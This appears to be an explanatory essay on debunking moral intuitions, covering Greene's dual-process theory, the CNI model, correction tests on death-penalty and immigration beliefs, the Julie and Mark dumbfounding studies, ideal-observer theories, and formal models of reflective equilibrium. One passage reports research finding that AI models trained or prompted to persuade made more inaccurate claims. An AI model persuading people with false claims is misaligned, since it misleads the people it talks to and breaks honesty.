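Lott also argues that some philosophers defend the doctrine of double effect on grounds that go beyond their intuitions about cases. Warren Quinn argues that harming people as a means treats them as material for the agent's own plans, which is incompatible with a community of free and equal people. According to Ralph Wedgwood, people are more involved as agents in consequences they intend than in those they only foresee, so they have stronger reasons to avoid intending bad consequences. Lott concludes, as with incest, that what matters is whether such a defence succeeds, whatever produced the intuitions.

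This leaves out the more common situation, in which a defence is plausible but not conclusive. Someone who finds Quinn's argument fairly convincing may become much more confident in it because it implies that pushing the man is wrong. If part of her certainty about that case is a response to personal force, she should lose some of the extra confidence. But she still has whatever support the argument provides by itself. Greene has not shown that the argument merely rationalizes an automatic response.

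### Can experience train good intuitions?

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that Greene underestimates intuitions. According to Greene's *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), Railton argues that intuitions come from sophisticated learning processes and can reflect a lifetime of experience. Railton imagines a defence lawyer who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She abandons her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. She couldn't have explained at the start what was going wrong, but she was responding to real signs that she had learned to recognise.

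Railton says something similar about a well-known story in which a brother and sister decide to have sex once, using contraception. Many people condemn them without being able to say why, and some psychologists have concluded that the condemnation has no basis. Railton replies that the siblings put their relationship at serious risk. People may have sensed this danger without putting it into words. If so, a learner should not discount a judgment just because the person making it can't explain it.

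Greene agrees that experience can produce good intuitions, but only if it includes representative cases and the feedback rewards the right things. He uses a distinction from computer science between model-based and model-free learning. A model-based learner builds a picture of how actions lead to outcomes and uses it to plan, while a model-free learner attaches good or bad feelings to actions that have turned out well or badly before. After enough training, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing it even when the rat is full, because the action still feels right.

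Greene thinks people react to Footbridge in a similar way. They have learned, from their own lives and from others, that violence usually has terrible consequences, so violent acts feel wrong. In the story, a violent act will have the best possible consequences. People still feel alarm, but their experience has not prepared them for a case in which the usual connection is reversed.

A deontologist can object that Greene is assuming his conclusion. He treats the alarm as misleading because pushing the man would produce the best outcome, but she thinks pushing him would still be wrong, so she considers the alarm accurate. Another version of Greene's argument avoids this problem. In ordinary life, violence nearly always both violates someone's rights and makes things worse. People would learn to feel alarm at violence whether it was wrong for one of these reasons or for both. Their alarm in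 a case where only one applies is therefore poor evidence about which reason matters. This is a good reason to give the alarm less weight, but it doesn't show that the man should be pushed.

Conscious planning also has a weakness. Greene gives the example of a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't detect. The rat will die whether it plans its route to the food or goes there by habit. Greene argues that a planner could at least use new information about the poison. But if a person is mistaken about which outcomes are worth pursuing, reasoning carefully about how to achieve them won't correct the mistake.

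### Concern for consequences or reluctance to act?

Dale and Gawronski mainly object to the dual-process theory itself. They argue that ordinary trolley experiments can't show what causes people's answers, because rejecting the consequentialist option counts as choosing the deontological one, and because the consequentialist option nearly always requires acting. Someone who would turn the trolley even to save just one other person isn't responding to the number of lives at stake, but these experiments would still classify her as a consequentialist.

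Gawronski and his colleagues developed the CNI model to separate these possibilities. They use four types of dilemma, in which a moral rule either forbids or requires an action and the action's benefits are either greater or smaller than its costs. From people's answers to all four, the model estimates three parameters between 0 and 1:

- C is sensitivity to consequences, the tendency to favour acting only when the benefits exceed the costs.
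- N is sensitivity to norms, the tendency to do what the moral rule requires.
- I is a general preference for inaction, whatever the rule or the consequences. (A value below 0.5 means a preference for action.)

When a rule forbids an action whose benefits exceed its costs, as in Footbridge, the probability that someone favours the action is

p = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I).

The first term covers answers that follow the consequences. The rest covers answers that come from a general willingness to act, rather than from the consequences or the rule. When the benefits are smaller than the costs, the first C drops out of the formula.

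Suppose, for example, that C is 0.2 and that N and I are both 0.5. People will favour the action 40% of the time when it does more good than harm, and 20% of the time when it does more harm than good. If a distraction reduces the 40% to 30%, there are at least two possible explanations: people may care less about consequences (C falls to about 0.07), or they may be more reluctant to act (I rises to 0.75). An ordinary trolley experiment can't distinguish these explanations. But when the action does more harm than good, the model predicts that approval will rise from 20% to about 23% if people care less about consequences, and fall to 10% if they are more reluctant to act.

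In two studies published in 2017, Gawronski and colleagues found that giving people a demanding extra task increased their preference for inaction without reducing their sensitivity to consequences. This conflicts with Greene's claim that concern for consequences depends on effortful reasoning. In two other studies, the researchers made the dilemmas more personal by asking people whether they would perform the action instead of whether it was acceptable. This made people less sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act. If deontological judgments come from emotional responses to personal harm, it should have made them more sensitive to norms.

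Greene could reply that reluctance to act is itself deontological, since "do no harm" is a moral rule, and that overcoming the reluctance takes effort. Dale and Gawronski answer that this can't explain all the results. In another study, putting people in a happy mood reduced their sensitivity to norms but not their preference for inaction. If emotion works through reluctance to act, happiness should have reduced that reluctance. If it works through sensitivity to norms, making the dilemmas more personal should have increased that sensitivity.

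The studies of personal involvement are weaker evidence than those of the extra task. What people would do and what they think is acceptable can differ for many reasons, as Dale and Gawronski acknowledge, and neither question varies personal force. But the results with the extra task are a serious problem for the indirect route. They suggest that people can take consequences into account without much effort, so any accuracy consequentialist judgments have may not come from careful reasoning.

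### How many verdicts depend on force?

None of this affects the finding that people judge the pole and the trapdoor differently. If force is irrelevant, a person who condemns using the pole but accepts using the trapdoor is wrong about at least one of them. A learner can look for such people by asking each person about both versions.

Many verdicts against pushing would pass this test. In the 2009 experiment, 67% of people rejected pushing the man with a pole and 41% rejected dropping him through a trapdoor with a nearby switch. Different people judged each case, but if nobody would accept the pole and reject the trapdoor, about 61% of the people who condemn the pole (41 out of 67) would condemn the trapdoor too. Force may make them more confident, but it doesn't determine their verdict, so a critic would need another argument to discredit that verdict.

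The argument from personal force also covers only a small part of what deontologists believe. They think people have duties to keep promises and tell the truth, and breaking these duties rarely involves personal force. To discredit those judgments, a critic would have to find out what influences them and then defend a new premise that this influence is morally irrelevant.

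## Judgments that rest on false factual beliefs

A critic who finds a factual mistake may not have to argue about values. In the factory example, the demolition chief only had to learn that someone was probably inside.

Some political disagreements look like this too. Many Americans who support the death penalty say it deters murder, and most opponents say it doesn't. If their disagreement is really about deterrence, better evidence about crime could settle it.

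### The correction test

To test whether a moral judgment rests on a false belief, a critic finds a factual belief that seems to support the judgment and checks it against the evidence. If the belief is false, the critic corrects it and asks the person to judge again. If the person's judgment changes, and people who received no correction keep theirs, the original judgment depended at least partly on the false belief.

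Even then, the critic has usually shown only that the old judgment was unsupported. Suppose a man thinks that the death penalty is justified if it deters murder, and that it does deter murder. If he learns that it doesn't, he loses his reason for supporting it, but the penalty could still be justified on other grounds. If he had believed that it is justified *only* if it deters murder, he would have to conclude that it is unjustified. A learner given only his verdict and the false belief behind it can't determine which principle he accepts, so it should set the verdict aside and ask him again.

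It can be hard to find the right belief to correct, because people often hold factual beliefs that fit their moral judgments without basing the judgments on them. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 people in northern California. Among supporters of the death penalty, 82% agreed that it was needed to show criminals that the country was serious about crime, compared with 3% of opponents. But respondents tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side, and they generally knew little about the facts. Ellsworth and Ross suggested that respondents' attitudes did not come from reasoned beliefs, and might instead be an emotional reflection of how they saw themselves ideologically.

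Moral views can also change factual beliefs. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, had people read essays about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about its drawbacks or benefits, but they changed what readers believed about both. In two other studies, the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good they expected it to do. So when a factual belief and a moral judgment are correlated, the judgment may have produced the belief, in which case correcting the belief would not change the judgment.

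### Does support for the death penalty depend on deterrence?

The easiest way to find out whether a moral judgment rests on a factual belief is to ask people what they would think if the belief were false. Radelet and Akers (1996), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, report two Gallup polls that did this. In 1986, 70% of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 51% said they would support it if new evidence proved it didn't deter murder. In 1991, the figures were 76% and 52%. Radelet and Akers conclude that belief in deterrence is a major reason for public support. But the same figures imply that about 70% of supporters would not have changed their minds. Ellsworth and Ross's respondents also said their attitudes would stay the same if they were wrong about deterrence.

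Some people may have more than one factual reason for a moral judgment, each sufficient on its own. According to Radelet and Akers, people often wrongly believe that murderers who escape execution will be free after a short time in prison. A woman who believes this, and also believes that the death penalty deters murder, might still support it after a critic corrected either belief alone, but abandon it if the critic corrected both. A critic who tested each correction separately would wrongly conclude that neither belief mattered. Zeisel and Gallup (1989) therefore did better by combining the two. They estimated that about a third of supporters might change their minds if convinced that there was no deterrent effect and that the alternative was life without parole. They thought that people's views depended mainly on moral considerations rather than useful consequences.

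In these polls, people were predicting how they would respond to evidence they hadn't seen. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) gave people evidence and measured their responses. They recruited about 680 people online who either supported the death penalty and believed that it reduced crime, or opposed it and believed that it didn't. Everyone read two research reports adapted from an older experiment. Each report said that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data showed no clear pattern. Participants then rated their support for the death penalty and their belief that it reduces crime on seven-point scales.

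Compared with two reports that the death penalty increases crime, two reports that it reduces crime raised belief in deterrence by about one point in both camps. Support for the penalty rose by about 0.7 points among its supporters but only 0.2 among its opponents. If the reports affected attitudes only by changing beliefs about deterrence, one can estimate how far attitudes depend on those beliefs:

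dependence = change in attitude / change in belief.

This gives about 0.7 for supporters and 0.2 for opponents. Many supporters seem to have relied on deterrence, while most opponents seem to have doubted it but opposed the penalty for other reasons. Opponents already averaged less than 2 on the scale of support, so they had little room to become more opposed but plenty of room to become less opposed.

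The estimate for supporters is probably too high for supporters in general, because Guess and Coppock left out people who supported the death penalty but doubted that it reduces crime. Those people's support can't depend on deterrence.

The reports described invented studies, so the experiment shows what people's judgments depend on but not which of their beliefs are false. Radelet and Akers tried to establish the facts by surveying 67 current and former presidents of three American associations for criminology and the study of law. About 84% said that the death penalty does not lower the murder rate, a view that only 41% of the public held in 1991. But in 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty increases murder, reduces it or has no effect. If the committee is right, both supporters and opponents of the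 death penalty should be uncertain about deterrence, and a critic who told supporters that there is definitely no deterrent effect would also be making an unsupported claim.

Guess and Coppock designed their experiments to test whether people react to unwelcome evidence by holding their views more strongly. In a famous 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and both sides reported becoming more extreme. If people usually reacted this way, a correction could push them further from the truth, and a change in their judgment would be weak evidence of what it had rested on. Guess and Coppock found no sign of this backlash. Across their experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. *Confronting core issues* cites similar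 results from Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who tested corrections to more than 50 political claims and found that the corrections generally made people's beliefs more accurate.

### Correcting beliefs about immigrants

Corrections can change a factual belief without changing the moral or political views that go with it. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments with Americans, who tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. Giving people the right figure improved their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes towards immigration.

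Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) had more success in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* In an experiment across several countries, people who learned the actual share of immigrants became less likely to say that there were too many. In the United States, giving people five statistics about immigration improved their attitudes towards immigrants already in the country, and the improvement was still there four weeks later. It did not change people's policy preferences overall, although Republicans became more willing to increase legal immigration.

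These judgments may have different grounds, which would help explain the results. Someone who says there are too many immigrants is comparing how many she thinks there are with how many she thinks there should be, so correcting her estimate can change her answer. Her views on policy may depend instead on what she thinks a country owes to outsiders, or on how she expects immigrants to affect wages or public services, and the correct number doesn't address these. A learner that corrects a belief should ask again about each judgment separately, even when they all seem to express the same attitude.

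Conversations with AI models may make corrections more effective, because a model can answer the particular reasons a person gives. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a model. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. The study tested factual beliefs, so it does not show that moral judgments would change too.

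A persuasive model may also be a poor source of corrections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with almost 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training or prompting the models to persuade made them more persuasive, largely because they offered more information, but also made their claims less accurate. If a model changes someone's mind with false claims, the new judgment is no better founded than the old one, so a researcher who uses a model to run the correction test has to check its claims.

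### People who don't believe the story

People sometimes say that no fact could change their judgment. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, found that 64% of the Americans they surveyed opposed genetically modified food, and that 71% of these opponents agreed it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Taken literally, their answers mean that evidence about safety is irrelevant. But someone convinced that the food is dangerous may not be able to imagine that it is safe, and may answer as if it were still dangerous.

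The story Railton discusses, about a brother and sister who have sex once, raises the same problem. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues wrote it to be free of harm: the siblings, Julie and Mark, use two forms of contraception, keep the encounter secret and feel closer afterwards. When people condemned the siblings and mentioned harm, the interviewer reminded them that there was none. Only 20% of participants approved at first, and 32% by the end. Haidt called sticking to a verdict without being able to explain it "moral dumbfounding", and concluded that such judgments come directly from feelings such as revulsion.

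The interview resembles a correction test. People gave a factual reason for their judgment and kept the judgment after the interviewer corrected the reason, so the reason appeared to have been a rationalisation. This conclusion is sound only if people accepted the correction. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, tested this by asking 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83) but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). None of the students rated every part above 40.

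Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, using arguments like Haidt's. At first, 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. The interviewers put the counterarguments to 19 of them, stressing that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their mind. Most of them dropped reasons they had given earlier, and 15 of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which counts as dumbfounding by Haidt's standard. But all 21 said afterwards that they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, all 17 said they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there was no harm.

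The interview had hardly changed the students' beliefs, though it had changed what they were willing to say. Many also dropped reasons that the counterarguments didn't address. Ten had objected that incest breaks a moral rule, which remains true if nobody gets hurt, but seven of them said they were dumbfounded after the interviewer insisted that there was no harm. Others had said that the siblings took a risk, and this objection also survives a harmless outcome, just as a drunk driver's safe arrival home is no reason to stop condemning drunk driving.

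These were small groups of psychology students, and the results do not prove that expected harm explains their disapproval. As Liu and Ditto's experiments suggest, some students may have expected harm because they disapproved. Five of the seven students who didn't object to the siblings' actions also doubted that those actions would have no bad consequences, so expecting some harm was not enough to make people condemn the siblings. The two groups differed most clearly over the siblings' relationship. Of the 21 students who disapproved, 19 couldn't believe that it would be unharmed, compared with one of the seven who didn't disapprove. In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues took into account students' beliefs about harm and the moral standards they accepted, and the share who were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero.

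A researcher who uses the correction test should therefore measure the factual belief again after trying to correct it. If the belief hasn't changed, the researcher has learned nothing about whether the judgment depends on it. A learner that asks people to suppose something is true has the same problem, because they may answer about a different situation from the one in the question.

### The fully informed judge

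Correcting one false belief may leave others in place. Some philosophers have therefore asked what a person would judge if she had all the facts. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall applied this idea to the death penalty in his opinion in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972). He thought that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment, and that if they were fully informed they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". But he expected evidence to have little effect on people who supported the penalty as retribution. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt point out that it isn't clear how much a person would need to know to count as fully informed.

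Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. He is consistent, has no special interest in the outcome, and has no passions that could distort his judgment. He is otherwise a normal person.

Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly confronting the desire with the relevant available information, represented vividly and at the right time. He then defined right acts as those permitted by the moral code that fully rational people would support for the society they expected to live in.

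In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the adviser is the same person with full information. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk will make him feel worse and clear liquids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids would be good for him. Railton explains moral rightness in terms of what would be rational if everyone's interests, understood in this way, counted equally.

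A method of this kind appears to need very little moral knowledge at the outset, because the person receives all the facts and either changes her judgment or keeps it, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. But people can also respond to facts that shouldn't matter. A juror who becomes harsher after learning the defendant's race is better informed but judges worse. Firth can exclude this only by making his observer free of such biases. Brandt's repetition causes a similar problem. A juror who looks at the same photographs of a victim's injuries twenty times learns little after the first few viewings, but she may keep becoming more severe, which would be an effect of the presentation rather than a correction.

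David Sobel raised another difficulty in 1994. To compare two ways of life, a fully informed person must know what each is like for the person living it. But experiencing one life affects how she reacts to the next, so her verdict could depend on which she experienced first. Some lives also can't be experienced with full information. Someone who knows modern cities well can't find out what life in a closed religious community is like for a member who has never known anything else.

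In 1995 Connie Rosati objected that a person would have to change a great deal to take in so much information. The person would need a better memory, a stronger imagination, and probably a different personality, since character affects what people notice and how they respond to it. Rosati doubts that the actual person has reason to defer to someone so different. Railton's adviser says what she would want for her actual self, not for her improved self, but this does not explain why the actual person should accept the advice.

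Sobel and Rosati mainly criticised accounts of what is good for a person, but their objections also apply to moral judgments when a judge has to know what each option would be like for the people it affects. The objections are much weaker against ordinary corrections of factual mistakes. The demolition chief didn't need to become a different person to understand that someone was in the factory, and he could see for himself why it mattered.

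### Misjudging who is in pain

A critic can also question many moral judgments at once by finding a mental process that regularly gives people false factual beliefs. O'Neill (2015), in *Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?*, does this for sympathy. People often decide whom to help partly by sensing who is in pain. O'Neill argues that sympathy frequently misleads people about who is in pain, so they should be less confident in moral beliefs that depend on sympathy.

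People can fail to sympathize with real pain. O'Neill cites research by Sophie Trawalter and colleagues in which white participants attributed less pain to Black people than to white people. People can also sympathize with things that feel no pain, such as robots. People who watched videos of someone treating a robot violently became more physically agitated than people who saw friendly treatment, and said they felt empathy for the robot. In an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu, participants followed instructions to destroy a robot they had interacted with, but one protested that the robot was innocent. Some soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to rescue robots.

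O'Neill thinks people should look for evidence of pain besides sympathy, at least until researchers have worked out when sympathy goes wrong, but she does not recommend ignoring sympathy. She suggests that critics could make similar arguments about other factual judgments that influence moral ones, such as judgments about what someone intended or what caused an accident.

O'Neill's argument doesn't depend on how sympathy evolved. She compares two women who both reason well about mathematics, one of whom learned from a good textbook and the other from a mystic who usually teaches falsehoods. Their education would be useful evidence if we didn't know how well they reasoned, but it adds nothing once we can check the reasoning itself. For the same reason, O'Neill thinks critics should start with the mental processes that directly produce moral beliefs, and turn to evolution only if they can't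 tell whether those processes are reliable.

Yeo says in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments* that arguments like O'Neill's do not seem to rely on any moral judgments, because their only criticism is of people's ability to detect non-moral facts. O'Neill is more cautious, and says she makes a "substantial moral assumption" that if sympathy helps people reach true moral beliefs, it does so by identifying who is in pain. Someone could reply that sympathy also helps people recognise loneliness or humiliation, and that it might do this well even if it is bad at detecting pain.

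The evidence about robots is also less clear than the evidence about race. A person can feel upset while smashing a robot without believing that it is in pain. She may instead think it is callous to destroy something that behaves like a living creature. O'Neill acknowledges that her argument needs a link between people's reactions and their beliefs about pain and obligation, and the soldiers' rescues are only indirect evidence of one. The research on race measured how much pain people attributed to others, so it is better evidence of a factual mistake. If a nurse gives a Black patient less pain relief because she underestimates his pain, a learner can reject her judgment as long as it assumes that equal pain calls for equal relief, which few people would dispute.

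### Where moral assumptions return

A false belief about a fact is a reason to doubt a moral judgment only if that fact bears on the judgment. Whether the death penalty deters murder matters to someone who thinks punishment should prevent crime, but it may not matter to someone who thinks murderers deserve to die. Critics can find out which facts a person relies on by correcting her beliefs and seeing whether her judgment changes. But whether she is right to rely on those facts is a moral question. If she changed her mind about a prisoner's punishment after learning that he was ugly, her new judgment would be mistaken even though it rested on a true belief.

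Some apparently factual beliefs also contain moral claims. Someone might oppose abortion because she believes that a fetus is a person. Biologists can tell her whether she is right if she means that it is a living human organism, but not if she means that it has a right to life, which is already most of her moral conclusion. The word "harm" can also contain a moral claim, as in the story of Julie and Mark. An interviewer can point out that nobody became pregnant or unhappy, but someone who thinks that siblings damage their relationship simply by having sex does not have a false belief about what happened. Brandt tried to avoid this problem by keeping evaluative language out of cognitive psychotherapy. A learner could do the same by replacing such words with plain descriptions of events, although it would then have to decide which events to describe.

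A judgment that survives the correction of a false belief may have had another ground all along. Kumar and May stress that debunking arguments challenge the reasons for which a person actually holds a belief, not every reason that could support it. If a supporter of the death penalty stops believing that it deters crime and appeals to desert instead, desert may already have been one of her reasons, or she may be looking for a way to keep her conclusion. A researcher can investigate which is true by asking for her reasons before giving her any evidence, or by asking about a case in which execution would deter others but the prisoner did not deserve to die.

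A newly discovered reason can still be a good one. Radelet and Akers point out that research on crime cannot show what murderers deserve, so if desert is her real reason, the critic will have to argue with her about what murderers deserve.

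## Judgments that conflict with a person's other commitments

A critic of the death penalty can argue from a supporter's other beliefs. Suppose a supporter thinks that the state may execute murderers because they deserve it, but also that it should never kill anyone who poses no threat. These beliefs conflict because a murderer locked in a cell poses no threat.

Her beliefs show that she has made a mistake somewhere, so the critic doesn't need the evidence about causes that the argument from paired cases requires.

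### Conflict sets and repairs

Suppose a woman accepts five claims:

- (a) It is wrong to cause serious suffering for the sake of small pleasures.
- (b) Factory farming causes serious suffering for the sake of small pleasures.
- (c) Factory farming is permissible.
- (d) Bullfighting causes serious suffering for the sake of small pleasures.
- (e) Bullfighting is permissible.

A conflict set is a group of commitments that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if the person gave up any one of them. The woman has two conflict sets, {a, b, c} and {a, d, e}.

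Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gives a method for listing the possible faults in a machine, such as an electronic circuit. An engineer knows what the circuit would do if every part worked, so if it does something else, at least one part must be faulty. A diagnosis is a set of parts whose failure would account for what the circuit did, with no part included unnecessarily. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, where a conflict set is a set of parts that can't all be working, given what the circuit did. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would make it miss a conflict set.

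The same method gives every minimal way to make a person's commitments consistent. Start with {a, b, c} and consider giving up each member in turn. If the woman gives up a, no conflict remains, so {a} is a repair. If she gives up b, she still has the conflict between a, d and e, so she must give up one of those too. Giving up a would make it unnecessary to give up b, which leaves {b, d} and {b, e}. Starting with c leads in the same way to {c, d} and {c, e}. (Reiter's original procedure for larger problems could miss some diagnoses, and Smith and Wilkerson helped to correct it.)

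| She gives up | She is left believing |
|---|---|
| a | Both practices cause serious suffering for small pleasures, and both are permissible |
| b and d | Causing such suffering is wrong, but neither practice causes it, and both are permissible |
| b and e | Factory farming does not cause such suffering and is permissible; bullfighting causes it and is wrong |
| c and d | Factory farming causes such suffering and is wrong; bullfighting does not cause it and is permissible |
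| c and e | Both practices cause such suffering, and both are wrong |

Once she has chosen a repair, she has to reject the claims she gives up, not just suspend judgment about them. Reiter proved that if the other parts of a machine are working, the parts in a diagnosis must be faulty. Similarly, if the woman keeps a and b, it follows that factory farming is wrong. A debunking argument would show only that her opinion of factory farming was unsupported.

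Listing the repairs adds no moral assumptions. According to *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021), a paper on computer reasoning about constraints, the conflict sets are also the minimal hitting sets of the repairs. Anyone who has one list can therefore work out the other.

To find these conflicts, a critic has to assume only that nothing is both wrong and permissible. Other charges of inconsistency require further assumptions. For example, "I may steal from you" contradicts "you may not steal from me" only if moral requirements apply equally to people in similar situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who rejected this principle would not seem to have understood what morality is. But a critic who uses the principle must again assume that the two people don't differ in any morally relevant way, since different verdicts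 may be correct if one is an unjustly rich oligarch and the other is a starving orphan.

The method also doesn't determine which repair to choose. In the formal theory of belief revision, logicians represent the choice by an "incision function", which removes at least one claim from every conflict, as *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) explains. Many functions do this. If the woman avoided choosing by keeping only the claims that no repair removes, she would keep none of her five, because at least one repair removes each of them.

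### Why the smallest repair may be wrong

Engineers usually prefer a diagnosis with a single faulty part because, according to Reiter, they expect parts to fail independently. If each part has a 1% chance of failing, one particular part is about 100 times as likely to have failed as two particular parts together. By the same reasoning, the woman should give up the principle against causing serious suffering for small pleasures (a).

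But she may be much more confident of the principle than of her opinions about farming and bullfighting. Suppose she is 99% confident of a, and 70% confident of each of c and e. If these are independent pieces of evidence, giving up both c and e is more plausible than giving up a by a factor of

(0.99 / 0.01) × (0.30 / 0.70)² ≈ 18.

Her confidence in b and d makes no difference, because both repairs keep them. If she had been 90% confident in each of the five claims, giving up a would have been nine times as plausible as giving up c and e.

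Moral errors are also less likely to be independent than mechanical faults are. If she is wrong about factory farming because she has never taken animals' suffering seriously, she is probably wrong about bullfighting for the same reason. If there is an 80% chance that e is false given that c is false, then giving up both c and e is about 37 times as plausible as giving up a.

The size of a repair also depends on how many cases someone has considered. If the woman approved of 20 cruel practices, she could restore consistency by giving up one principle or 20 verdicts. Under a rule of making the fewest changes, she would keep the verdicts because there are more of them. Under the same rule, a slaveholder who believed in human equality but approved of every custom of the plantation would have kept his approvals and given up his belief in equality. The size of a repair also depends on how principles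 are worded. If the woman stated her principle as two, one about farms and one about bullrings, giving it up would count as two changes.

The woman can sometimes rule out repairs by investigating, just as engineers take further measurements to choose between diagnoses. She can find out how farm animals and bulls live and die. If she confirms b and d, she must give up either a or both c and e. Facts about animals can't settle this choice, unless one of her moral beliefs depends on a further factual mistake.

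### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers would decide what to revise by reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to each other in light of relevant arguments and theories. A person looks for principles that fit her judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes whichever seems less plausible, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree.

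Rawls proposed starting from considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also thought people could leave out judgments they were unsure of. Critics reply that those may be the judgments people most need. Someone with far-right convictions, for example, may feel only a vague attraction to equality. If he left it out because he was unsure of it, he would discard it before he could find a principle that supported it.

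If the person changes only a few judgments to fit a principle close to her existing views, she reaches a narrow equilibrium. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide one, which also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects. The woman might reach a narrow equilibrium that keeps her approval of farming and bullfighting by restricting principle a to human suffering, but to reach a wide one she would have to ask why only human suffering should matter.

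Daniels adds that the background theories need some support besides the judgments they are supposed to justify. Suppose the woman adopts a theory on which animals' pain hardly matters, and her only reason is that the theory allows factory farming. The theory then gives her no new reason to think that factory farming is permissible.

New factual beliefs can also lead people to change a principle. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) summarises an example from Manuel Cordes about the double jeopardy rule in British law, which prevented courts from retrying someone for the same crime. DNA testing made it possible to show that an acquitted person was guilty. The rule then conflicted with people's judgments about such cases, and they changed the rule rather than their judgments.

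### A formal model

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a model that a computer can run. A simulated person has a set of commitments, which may be inconsistent, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The model scores the combination on three measures:

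- Account is how well the theory fits the commitments. The score falls for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and for each implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity is higher when the theory has few principles and many implications.
- Faithfulness is how far the person has kept her initial commitments. She loses nothing by adding new ones.

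The overall score is

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the weights α_A, α_S and α_F add up to 1. The simulated person chooses the theory that gives the highest score with her current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest score with that theory. She repeats these steps until nothing changes.

In one set of examples, principle P implies claims 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6, while principle Q implies claims 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. Suppose the person starts by accepting Q and claims 3, 4 and 5. Since Q conflicts with 4, she could restore consistency by giving up either. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she gives up Q and adopts P, because P implies all her other commitments.

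In another example, she starts by accepting claims 3 to 7, which are consistent, but no single principle implies all of them. Principles P and Q score equally well, so she ends up with one of them at random. If she adopts P, she drops claim 7 and reverses her view of 6. If she adopts Q, she drops claim 3 and reverses her view of 4. Either way, she gives up judgments that did not conflict with anything in order to have a simpler theory. If the truth about the subject is complicated, some of those judgments may have been correct. A learner using this model should not treat every changed judgment as an error.

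Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments. In 95% of them, the person reached the highest possible score, and in three-quarters of those, the final theory implied all of her commitments and nothing else. In another 500 simulations with random weights, the corresponding figures were 88% and 65%. The procedure therefore usually achieves its own aims, but these results don't establish whether those aims lead to moral truth.

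The weights also affect how much the method changes a person's opinions. Some critics say reflective equilibrium makes people cling to their existing opinions, while its defenders say it removes inconsistencies. Beisbart and colleagues point out that whether either claim is true depends on the weights, and they don't argue for any particular weights. For simplicity, they also leave out how confident the person is in each commitment, although they say this would be easy to add. In the farming example, her confidence determined which repair was more plausible.

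People who use the method may still disagree. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran simulations with the same model. According to Brun and colleagues, a simulated person often, but not always, reached the same result from the same starting point. People with different starting points seldom reached the same result, though their final positions were compatible more often than their initial ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a few equilibria. They later found that simulated people in better-connected groups were more likely to agree, but these people took one another's verdicts into account, so their agreement was not independent evidence that they were right.

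### Does a conflicting case change a principle?

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether people change a principle after making a judgment that conflicts with it. In the Transplant dilemma, a doctor can save five dying patients by killing one person and taking his organs. People overwhelmingly condemn this, yet most also agree that, in life-or-death situations, one should always take whatever means are necessary to save the most lives.

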